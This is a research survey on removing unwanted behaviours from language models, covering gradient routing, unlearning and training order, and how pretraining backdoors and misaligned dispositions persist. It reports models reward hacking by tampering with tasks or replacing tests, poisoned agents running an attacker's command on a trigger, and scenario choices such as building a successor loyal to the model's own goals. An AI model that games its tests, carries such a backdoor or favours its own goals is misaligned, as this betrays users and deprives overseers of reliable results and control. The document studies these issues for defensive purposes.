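Gradient routing controls where in a model something is learned, so the developer doesn't have to detect it afterwards. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which determines how to change every weight. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient so that examples with a certain label change only a reserved set of weights. After training, the developer deletes those weights, which ideally also removes whatever the labelled examples taught. The method doesn't depend on when something was learned, so it can isolate a subject that is scattered throughout training. But the developer has to choose the label in advance.

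In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a model with 28 million weights trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the total. When labels were complete, filtering out these stories and training again was the most robust approach. But when some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing made the model forget more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

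The same incomplete labels work better for routing than for filtering, which Cloud and colleagues explain by absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds up something useful for predicting forest stories in the reserved weights. Those weights then help the model predict unlabelled forest stories fairly well, so the main weights have less left to learn from them.

Suppose that predicting forest stories well takes a total adjustment of 10, which the main and reserved weights can supply between them. Training on each story closes half the remaining gap. Labelled stories change only the reserved weights, while unlabelled stories divide the change equally between the two sets. If the two kinds alternate, beginning with a labelled story, the main weights end up supplying only 1.7 of the 10. If the developer had filtered out the labelled stories and trained on the unlabelled ones, the main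 weights would have supplied all 10.

Absorption can also extend to related words that were not labelled. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Their largest test was less convincing. They routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights, and deleting the reserved part hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. The team then repaired the model with a little ordinary training and retrained it on two virology examples. After that, its loss was still 0.18 nats higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 nats higher on ordinary text, so the removal was selective but fairly small.

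### Newer tests on language models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed which part of the gradient to block and measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the main weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of the total, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so by this measure less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the comparison covered only models with 8 million to 64 million weights.

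In a more realistic test, the team removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that had trained on Wikipedia. Labels on whole articles miss the biology in articles about medicine or chemistry, so filtering out only the biology articles leaves some biology in the training data. Filtering out the neighbouring subjects too removes more biology but loses useful knowledge. Gradient routing removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

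The removal was also hard to undo. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore biology knowledge to its original level, the same as for the strict filter. It took only 50 steps after RMU, which disrupts a finished model's activations. Shilov and colleagues caution that they used small models and measured only how well those models predict text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own removable module during pretraining. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The team compared the modules with adapters that they trained later, one per subject, on a model that had not seen the labelled material. Training adapters this way is close to having one adapter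 per stage.

With complete labels, modules and later adapters removed the subjects about equally well, and both came close to filtering. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and the later adapters both scored 0.85. The score is the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the removed subjects as well as the model does after removal, so lower is better. The main model had learned from the unlabelled texts before the adapters existed, and switching off an adapter can't remove what the main model already learned. An adapter for a late stage would have the same weakness if earlier stages contained some of the same material.

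The later adapters also interfered with one another. Performance generally fell when Roland and colleagues switched on several at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone. Adapters from successive training stages might combine better, because each would be trained with the earlier ones switched on. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would preserve the separation their modules created in pretraining.

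### Quarantining reward hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to cheating. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to the model before reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to throw away. A monitor checks the model's attempts for cheating. Training on a flagged attempt changes only the disposable adapter, while training on any other attempt changes both. Flagging an attempt doesn't change its reward, so the model gains no extra reward by cheating in ways that the monitor misses.

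The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that the model could solve honestly or by tampering with the task. The monitor recognised only one of several kinds of cheating. When the team lowered the reward for cheating that the monitor detected, the model gave up that kind and cheated in another way on about 26% of puzzles. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles during training, but on only 1.6% after the team deleted the disposable adapter, below its starting rate of 4.7%. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than at the start. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after the team deleted one, so the routing accounted for most of the reduction.

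The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't recognise never became common in this experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already earning the full reward through the recognised kind, so it had little to gain from trying others. This explanation doesn't cover some of their smaller experiments, in which the model cheated in both recognised and unrecognised ways during training, and deleting the adapter still suppressed both.

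GRAFT often improved the intended skill less than lowering the reward did. If the model cheats on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Some of the intended skill may also end up in the disposable adapter. To guard against this, the team regularly switched that adapter off and trained the model on tasks where the model couldn't cheat or where cheating lowered the reward. This training made no clear difference in the arithmetic puzzles, but without it, performance fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments.

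They also tried a version with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B. Half the example solutions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas the original model cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods they compared, including a version of GRAFT without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. They trained only one model per method, so small differences mean little. They also point out that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is ignoring its user.

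A smaller experiment from 2026 was designed to avoid needing labels for the model's attempts. It used programming problems with a loophole that let Qwen3-4B replace the tests for its own solution. The first method sorted the model's attempts along a direction given by the average difference in activations between a few made-up cheating and honest solutions. In an early run, the cheating examples came from a different source than the honest ones, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them. The method appeared to work perfectly, but a direction based on vampires and werewolves worked just as well. Once the model wrote all the solutions itself, none of the directions sorted them accurately enough.

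The researcher then used the made-up examples only to choose the starting weights of two adapters, one leaning towards cheating and the other towards honest solutions, and relied on absorption for the rest. With both adapters on, the trained model cheated on 52.9% of problems. Deleting the cheating adapter cut this to 19.5%, about 63% lower, and the model then solved 17.2% of problems honestly. But a control run with the two starting directions swapped gave nearly the same result, with 22% cheating and 15% solved. The choice of direction therefore seems to have contributed little, and the best results for quarantining a behaviour still come from methods that use at least some labels.

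## How training order changes gradient-based unlearning

A developer has to set up gradient routing before training, but can apply gradient-based unlearning with only the finished model and the forget set. This method trains the model further to make the forget set's answers less likely. The result still depends on the training history, as Yu and colleagues showed in 2025 by teaching models the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearning one of them.

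### Three ways to make an answer less likely

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the logarithm of this probability. Gradient ascent runs the same training in reverse, by minimising

L_GA = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

The logarithm can fall without limit, so the formula sets no point at which training should stop. When Ilharco and colleagues tried this training on GPT-2, the model lost the ability to write.

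*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a simple replacement. NPO is preference optimisation without the better answers. With π_ref for the model before unlearning and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), it minimises

L_NPO = average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

Differentiating this shows that NPO pushes each answer in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

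w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, w falls to 0.18 by the time an answer is 100 times less likely than it was at the start, and to 0.02 by the time it is 10,000 times less likely. NPO's updates therefore get weaker on answers it has already suppressed. Its side effects can be much smaller than those of gradient ascent. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the text most closely related to the forget set by up to 12.85, while NPO multiplied it by at most 1.65.

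SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length |y|:

L_SimNPO = average of −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ)

Researchers often set the margin γ to 0, and the version in Yu and colleagues' paper also leaves out the length. The strength of the push then depends on how likely the answer is now, regardless of how likely it was at the start. SimNPO also does nothing to keep the model close to its starting point, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that the model often drifts away from it and loses useful ability.

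### Four datasets in four orders

Yu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages. Three stages always came in the same order: 4,000 instruction-following examples, 4,000 questions about TOFU's invented authors, and 8,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The remaining stage, which came first, second, third or last, used the future forget set of 4,500 standard answers that all opened with the same sentence. The team applied each of the three unlearning methods to all 20 resulting models.

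Their forget score is the fall in the average log likelihood of the standard opening and 20 similar phrases. A higher score means that the model forgot more. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, with the last column treating them as natural logarithms:

| When the model learned the standard answers | Forget score | Roughly how many times less likely the phrases became |
|---|---|---|
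| First | 14.9 | 3 million |
| Second | 7.2 | 1,300 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3,600 |
| Last | 2.9 | 18 |

The standard answers were hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. It concerns the speed of unlearning, unlike the recency signal in a model's activations. They found it in nearly all 15 combinations of model and method. They name one exception, SimNPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, though their scores appear to show a second, SimNPO on Qwen2.5-14B. SimNPO pushes hardest on the answers a model is most confident in, which are probably the ones it learned last. This may partly cancel the effect, but that is only a guess.

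Llama-3.1-8B forgot slightly less when the answers came second than when they came third, so the effect also does not change steadily with how early the answers were learned. The content of the later stages probably matters as much as their number. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten more. It could still use the first fact in 8 to 9% of cases when the later facts came as repeated statements, compared with 44 to 48% when they came as varied examples. The wording of the first fact made little difference.

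Yu and colleagues suggest that the model fits the last stage's data especially well because the learning rate drops towards the end of training. They found the recency effect with two schedules for lowering the learning rate. It appeared at every unlearning rate they tried on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only at the larger rates on a Llama model. They ran most combinations only once. When they repeated the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs with four random seeds, the results were close together for the first few steps and then spread out.

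In both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, two versions trained in different orders diverged during unlearning, although they started with almost the same probabilities on the material to be forgotten and the material to be retained. Earlier research had treated starting probability, which should be high when a model fits the material well, as the main predictor of how unlearning proceeds. The training order had left some difference in the weights that the starting probabilities did not reveal.

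### How much mathematics the models lost

Unlearning the standard answers also changed the models' accuracy on GSM8K, by an amount that depended on the training order. In the largest models, the change differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. A developer could test an unlearning recipe on one model, see little harm, and then find that the same recipe makes another model much worse at mathematics, even though both models trained on the same data.

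Slower forgetting often went with better retention. This is partly expected when every model gets the same number of unlearning steps, because a model that has barely begun to forget has also had less chance to be damaged. Stopping each model at the same level of forgetting would be fairer and might show a smaller gap in retention.

But the trade-off doesn't explain everything. When the team raised the learning rate fivefold on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the version that had learned the standard answers last was still the slowest to forget them, and it also lost the most of its other abilities. The learning rate can also reverse comparisons between unlearning methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on a model that takes images and text. RMU did clearly better than the other method at one learning rate and much worse at a rate five times higher.

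### Forgetting a wording or forgetting an answer

Forgetting is superficial if the model stops giving an answer in one phrasing but can still give it in other words, and deep if all reasonable paraphrases are suppressed too. Yu and colleagues tested whether training order affects which kind occurs, using Llama-3.2-3B and 40 questions. Each question had one answer in two wordings, plus an opposite answer. They trained the model on the three sets of answers in all six possible orders, then applied gradient ascent to only one of the two wordings and observed the effect on the other.

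The paraphrase became less likely along with the targeted wording in only two of the six training orders, the two in which the model had learned the targeted wording before anything else. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. The difference began to show after five passes through the data and was clear after ten.

Forgetting was also superficial when the model learned the opposite answer, then the targeted wording, then its paraphrase. This doesn't fit the explanation that the later wording builds on the earlier one, so that pushing down the earlier one pushes down both. The pattern may also be a coincidence. If two of the six orders had produced deep forgetting at random, the chance of getting exactly these two would be 1 in 15.

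A test that repeats the wording used for unlearning can't reveal superficial forgetting. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) measures how much such a test can miss. The researchers trained LLaVA, a model for images and text, on multiple-choice science questions with the options in four different orders, then unlearned some of the questions in their original order. Of the questions the model then got wrong in that order, it got 25% right in every other order. For a model retrained without those questions, the figure was 6%. On a second set of questions, the two models differed little (9% against 7%).

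### Why two histories drift apart

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. As an invented example, suppose the forget set pulls one weight towards 8. The weight is at 7.9 in a model that learned the forget set last, and at 7 in a model where later training moved it. Each step of gradient ascent pushes the weight further from 8 in proportion to its distance from 8, here by 10% of that distance.

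| Steps of gradient ascent | Weight if the forget set came last | Weight if other training followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 36 | 4.9 | −22.9 | 27.8 |

If retraining without the forget set would put the weight at about 5, 12 steps are right for one model and 36 for the other. The developer of a one-weight model could stop when the error on the forget set reached a chosen level, but two models with many weights can have the same error and still differ in several directions, each of which grows at its own rate.

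In the general case, let Δ₀ be the difference between the weights of two models that learned the same data in different orders. After t steps of gradient ascent on the forget set, the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

X holds the inputs of the k forget-set examples, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. The right answers have dropped out of the formula because both models are moving away from the same ones, so nothing pulls the two models back together. M is zero in directions that the forget set doesn't involve and positive in those that it does, where the difference can only grow. The theorem says that, after enough steps, the average squared gap between the two models' predictions is at least

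c(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ are positive numbers that don't depend on t. For training data drawn from continuous distributions, there is zero probability that the two orders leave no difference for unlearning to amplify.

The gap between the two unlearned models keeps growing, while the gap between the two models retrained without the forget set is fixed. If both unlearned models stayed close to their retrained counterparts, the first gap could not become much larger than the second, so at least one must eventually end up far from its counterpart.

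The theorem's bound holds only "eventually", which makes it less useful as practical advice. It may not apply until after many steps, and in linear regression gradient ascent ruins almost any model if it runs long enough, as the −22.9 in the table suggests. A sensible developer would stop much earlier, so the experiments are more relevant, because the language models began to diverge within a few updates.

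Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can't do all three of the following: ignore the training history, use only gradients from the forget set, and reliably match a retrained model. A developer therefore has to give up one of them. To use the training history, the developer must keep records or checkpoints. Using other gradients requires training on retained data as well, and the amount needed tends to grow as the model's knowledge becomes more varied. For most unwanted behaviours, matching a retrained model is the easiest of the three to give up.

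The proof covers gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments also cover NPO and SimNPO. Neither the proof nor these experiments cover methods that also train the model on the skills to be retained, such as Gradient-Difference in the robot experiments, or methods that use an earlier checkpoint, such as rollback, weight interpolation and Model State Arithmetic.

The ordinary task vector is a borderline case, because it uses only the forget set and ignores the history. In the linear model, with a small enough learning rate, subtracting it at strength α multiplies the difference between two histories by at most 1 + α in any direction. So the difference stays bounded, but subtraction doesn't remove it.

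### Hard to push away, easy to subtract

Gradient ascent starts slowly on recently learned material because the model fits it so well. If the model gives the next word a probability p, the gradient with respect to that word's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.001 when p = 0.999. If later training has lowered p to 0.9, then 1 − p is 0.1 and the gradient is a hundred times larger. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, describe the same effect for a whole set of weights. Near the point where a model fits its data, the gradient is roughly the curvature of the loss multiplied by the distance from that point, so it is almost zero at the point itself.

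A weak gradient can't fully explain the recency effect, because Yu and colleagues used AdamW, a training algorithm that scales small gradients up into steps of roughly normal size. But even a normal step makes little visible difference at first, because the forget score measures the fall in log likelihood. Suppose a word has a probability p of 99.9%. Lowering its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 4.7 takes p to 90% and reduces the log likelihood by only 0.1. Lowering the log-odds by another 4.7 takes p to about 8% and reduces the log likelihood by a further 2.5.

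Subtraction avoids this problem because it uses the whole weight change from the stage, which can be large even if the gradient was close to zero by the end. It is exact for the last stage but becomes less accurate after later training, while gradient ascent becomes quicker. If a fault entered in the last stage, the developer therefore has good reason to return to the weights from before that stage instead of unlearning.

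Chew and colleagues state the advantage formally. Removing knowledge that fine-tuning introduced need cost the model none of its other knowledge, because the developer can return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, under their assumptions, the loss in other knowledge is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where γ is the required amount of forgetting and the other letters are constants that make the result positive. The zero cost for fine-tuned knowledge leaves out anything useful that the fine-tuning also taught.

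### Older knowledge that is harder to remove

The recency effect appears in experiments that compare short fine-tuning stages with one another. Experiments that compare fine-tuning with pretraining find the opposite, that older knowledge is harder to remove. Chew and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented faces and landmarks, and compared these with real ones the models already knew. Under NPO, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

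In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning damaged other abilities in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing 50 invented people that the model had learned in fine-tuning lowered its score on a general test by at most about 10%. Removing 20 celebrities it knew from pretraining lowered the score by more than 90%. They suggest this is because pretraining had linked the celebrities to many other things the model knew. However, they report using LoRA for the invented people and don't mention it for the celebrities. If they changed all the weights to remove the celebrities, some of the extra damage may come from that difference in method.

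Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on texts they had inserted during pretraining, instead of using invented fine-tuning data. They tried three methods on their largest model, which had 8 billion weights. None of the methods made the model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen texts while keeping its performance on everything else.

Refreshing old knowledge before removing it may help. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning* reports that fine-tuning a model on the forget set first made the later forgetting smoother and improved retention by 10 to 50%. Yu and colleagues also usually saw better retention when the forget set came last in training.

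Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in much more than timing, including how often each fact appears in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, isolated the effect of frequency by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then applied unlearning to questions about a single attribute, such as a person's employer. In a model with 20 million weights, correct answers fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But when asked to complete a biography instead, the model still did about 20 percentage points better on the frequent people. Common facts were also harder to remove from OLMo-7B, which they tested on real knowledge such as capital cities. Frequency may therefore explain much of why pretrained knowledge is hard to unlearn, regardless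 of when it was learned.

### Wording, memorisation and longer training

The way training data presents a fact also affects how easily unlearning removes it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on the same invented facts in different forms. Facts were easier to remove when the models had seen each one in several paraphrases, even when the test used a new wording. They were much harder to remove when the training text had mixed them with facts that the model should keep. The paraphrasing result is hard to reconcile with the science questions, where training on several versions left more recoverable knowledge after unlearning. Reordering multiple-choice options may have a different effect from rewording a sentence.

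Memorisation is a more direct rival to the recency effect, because models usually remember recent material best. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, define the memorisation of an example as

P(correct, if trained with the example) − P(correct, if trained without it)

A typical photo of a cat might have a memorisation score of 0.01, because a model recognises it whether or not it was trained on that photo. A mislabelled photo might score 0.9. In experiments on image classifiers, most unlearning methods did worse on highly memorised examples, and all of them did worse when the classifier represented the forgotten and retained images similarly.

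Chang and Khanna conclude that memorisation makes unlearning easier, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues find. In their theory, a model that memorises an example relies on details specific to that example, so unlearning it disturbs the others less. The two papers define success differently. Zhao and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, and an example that was never memorised meets this test almost automatically because there is nothing to remove. Chang and Khanna ask whether unlearning can move the model away from its current solution at all. Both papers find that unlearning is harder when the forgotten and retained data are similar.

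Some examples are harder to unlearn than others, even within one dataset learned in a single stage. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores examples by the pathways they use inside the model, and the hard ones tend to use longer and deeper pathways. When the researchers used this score to pick a hard forget set from TOFU, the model forgot less of that set than of the usual one and lost more of its other knowledge.

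Longer training can change how hard unlearning is, even when the data and its order stay the same. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) studied models that first fit their training images and began to do well on new ones only after a long plateau. Unlearning became harder as training went on, until this late improvement, and then became easier. In one comparison, they tried to make a small image classifier forget 15% of the images in two categories. After unlearning, the classifier still got 25% of those images right when they started from an early checkpoint, but only 4% when they started from a late one. Reaching the late checkpoint takes five to six times as much training, so Liang and Li present it as a way to study unlearning rather than as a routine step.

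## Misbehaviour learned in pretraining

Rolling back a training stage can't remove misbehaviour the model learned earlier, and may make it worse if the stage had been suppressing it. Suppose a base model gives harmful advice in 40% of risky conversations, and post-training lowers this to 5% but also teaches the model to flatter people. A developer who returns to the base model to remove the flattery also brings the harmful advice back to 40%. Even a partial return can undo the suppression. In Gemma-3-12B, a mix with only 10% base weights lost most of post-training's improvement on a toxicity test.

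Developers who returned to a point before the misbehaviour began would have to repeat nearly the whole training run. How often developers face this problem depends on what misbehaviour models learn in pretraining and how much of it lasts through post-training.

### Reading about badly behaved AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then do the same when it acts as the assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and only the text about AI differed. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most mentions of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on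 ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team had written invented documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not for the remaining 1,503. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

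| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the aligned action. The extra text about bad behaviour removed that preference in the scenarios it matched and had no effect in the others. The text about good behaviour had a large effect in both. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that pretraining can teach good conduct than that it can teach bad conduct. The best evidence that it can teach bad conduct comes from the filtered model, which chose the misaligned action 14 to 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary one.

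All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. About 176,000 of these examples concerned safety. Afterwards, with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, although the system prompt may account for some of the change.

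The model that had read extra text about bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although it should have been more misaligned if what it learned had simply persisted. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the text only near the end of base-model training, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. In this experiment, the misbehaviour that lasted was acquired late, so a developer could remove it by returning to a slightly earlier checkpoint.

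Post-training might have reduced the misbehaviour more with different data. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. The team also trained each version only once, used no reinforcement learning, and measured choices between two written options rather than actions. Training on text about well-behaved AI did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

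### Planted behaviours that lasted

Backdoors are a cleaner test of persistence because the experimenter knows that the behaviour came only from pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first such test on language models that were later trained into chatbots. They planted four behaviours separately in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data using supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

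Three of the four behaviours lasted through post-training. Models still produced gibberish when a trigger was present, in some cases for every prompt. They still repeated private text from their prompts, and they still favoured particular products or false facts, which needed no trigger. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not last. After safety training, the poisoned models gave harmful answers no more often than clean ones. But their answers often became nonsense when the trigger was present, so even here post-training had not restored normal behaviour.

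In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a planted behaviour through a longer sequence that included reinforcement learning. Their models became agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a command chosen by an outsider. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Persistence depended heavily on the model's size and on the trigger:

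| Model size | Success after all post-training, main trigger | Success after all post-training, second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent that ran it in 8% of attempts would score about 93%. This is a sensible measure of danger, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it can make the behaviour look more consistent than it is.

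The study also gives a real example of a behaviour that became visible later in training than it was learned. The behaviour was rare in the base models, which had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and became common only after supervised fine-tuning. A developer comparing checkpoints would have blamed the fine-tuning data, which was clean. Repeating the fine-tuning from the base model with other clean data would probably have brought the behaviour back, as with the 14-day refund deadline in the invented example.

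The developer might not have noticed the behaviour in the first place. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### Planted behaviours that disappeared

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one pretraining backdoor was easy to remove. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger was present. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

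The same paper reports that 50 to 100 examples of this kind sharply reduced the success rate of a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, to below 30%. But that backdoor came from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how easily a model loses something it learned in pretraining. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changed only a small number of weights, which would make the backdoor easier to remove.

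To test whether timing within pretraining mattered, they planted the German backdoor at three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 updates. With the learning rate held constant, the model learned it equally fast at all three, but the team did not compare how long it lasted from each starting point. When they continued clean pretraining from the last checkpoint, the backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Going from 100 to 1,000 clean updates therefore removes about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction of the same size takes longer.

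The order of poisoned and clean examples did matter in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned a backdoor at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. When the poisoned examples came at the end of a run with a falling learning rate, the model barely learned the backdoor because the last updates were too small.

Model size does not explain why some pretraining backdoors lasted and this one did not. Pythia-6.9B is larger than any of the models in the October 2026 study, where larger models held on to the behaviour better. What the later training contained seems to matter more:

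| Planted behaviour | Did later training include prompts that called for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Yes, German questions with English answers | Almost gone |
| Complying with harmful requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, harmful requests with safe answers | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Gibberish, repeated prompts, biased preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | Probably very few | Lasted |
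| Running an outsider's command (Hu and colleagues) | Probably none | Lasted, especially in larger models |

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts where it would otherwise have given a different answer. A model that produces gibberish only after a trigger already answers ordinary questions sensibly, so training it on more sensible answers to such questions barely affects the gibberish. But the model tends to answer German questions in German, so training it to answer them in English works directly against that tendency. The misaligned choices in *Alignment Pretraining* also fit this explanation, since the safety examples covered a different kind of bad behaviour.

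If this is right, removal by date will miss misbehaviour learned in pretraining, but further training may still remove it. To do that, the developer has to know what the misbehaviour is and find prompts that bring it out. This is feasible for harmful advice, but much harder for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

The kind of post-training may matter as well. In an earlier experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, backdoors lasted through safety training that included reinforcement learning, particularly in large models that reasoned before answering. But the team had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, after pretraining.

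### Does pretraining pull models back?

Post-training can suppress a behaviour without removing it, and further training may then bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that we should expect this because pretraining uses much more data than post-training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the larger datasets. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a little data from some later fine-tuning. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As D₃ grows, both get worse, and

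dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion during it, so k is about 140. Later fine-tuning should then disturb what the models learned in post-training roughly 140 times as much as what they learned before it. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

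They ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets, saved three checkpoints during training and recorded each checkpoint's answers. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. The result is consistent with a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. But a later checkpoint has already been in the earlier one's state, and this alone might make it easier to return.

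In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The more good examples a model had seen, the faster it got worse at first. The decline then slowed, which the team takes as a sign that the model was back near its pretrained state. The early decline was steeper in larger Qwen models, and steeper in TinyLlama after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. The TinyLlama result is the most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining matters, although checkpoints from the same run also differ in other ways.

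A weakness of this design is that the bad examples push the model in the same direction as the supposed pull of pretraining. Training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even if pretraining exerted no pull, and a model that starts out safer has more safety to lose.

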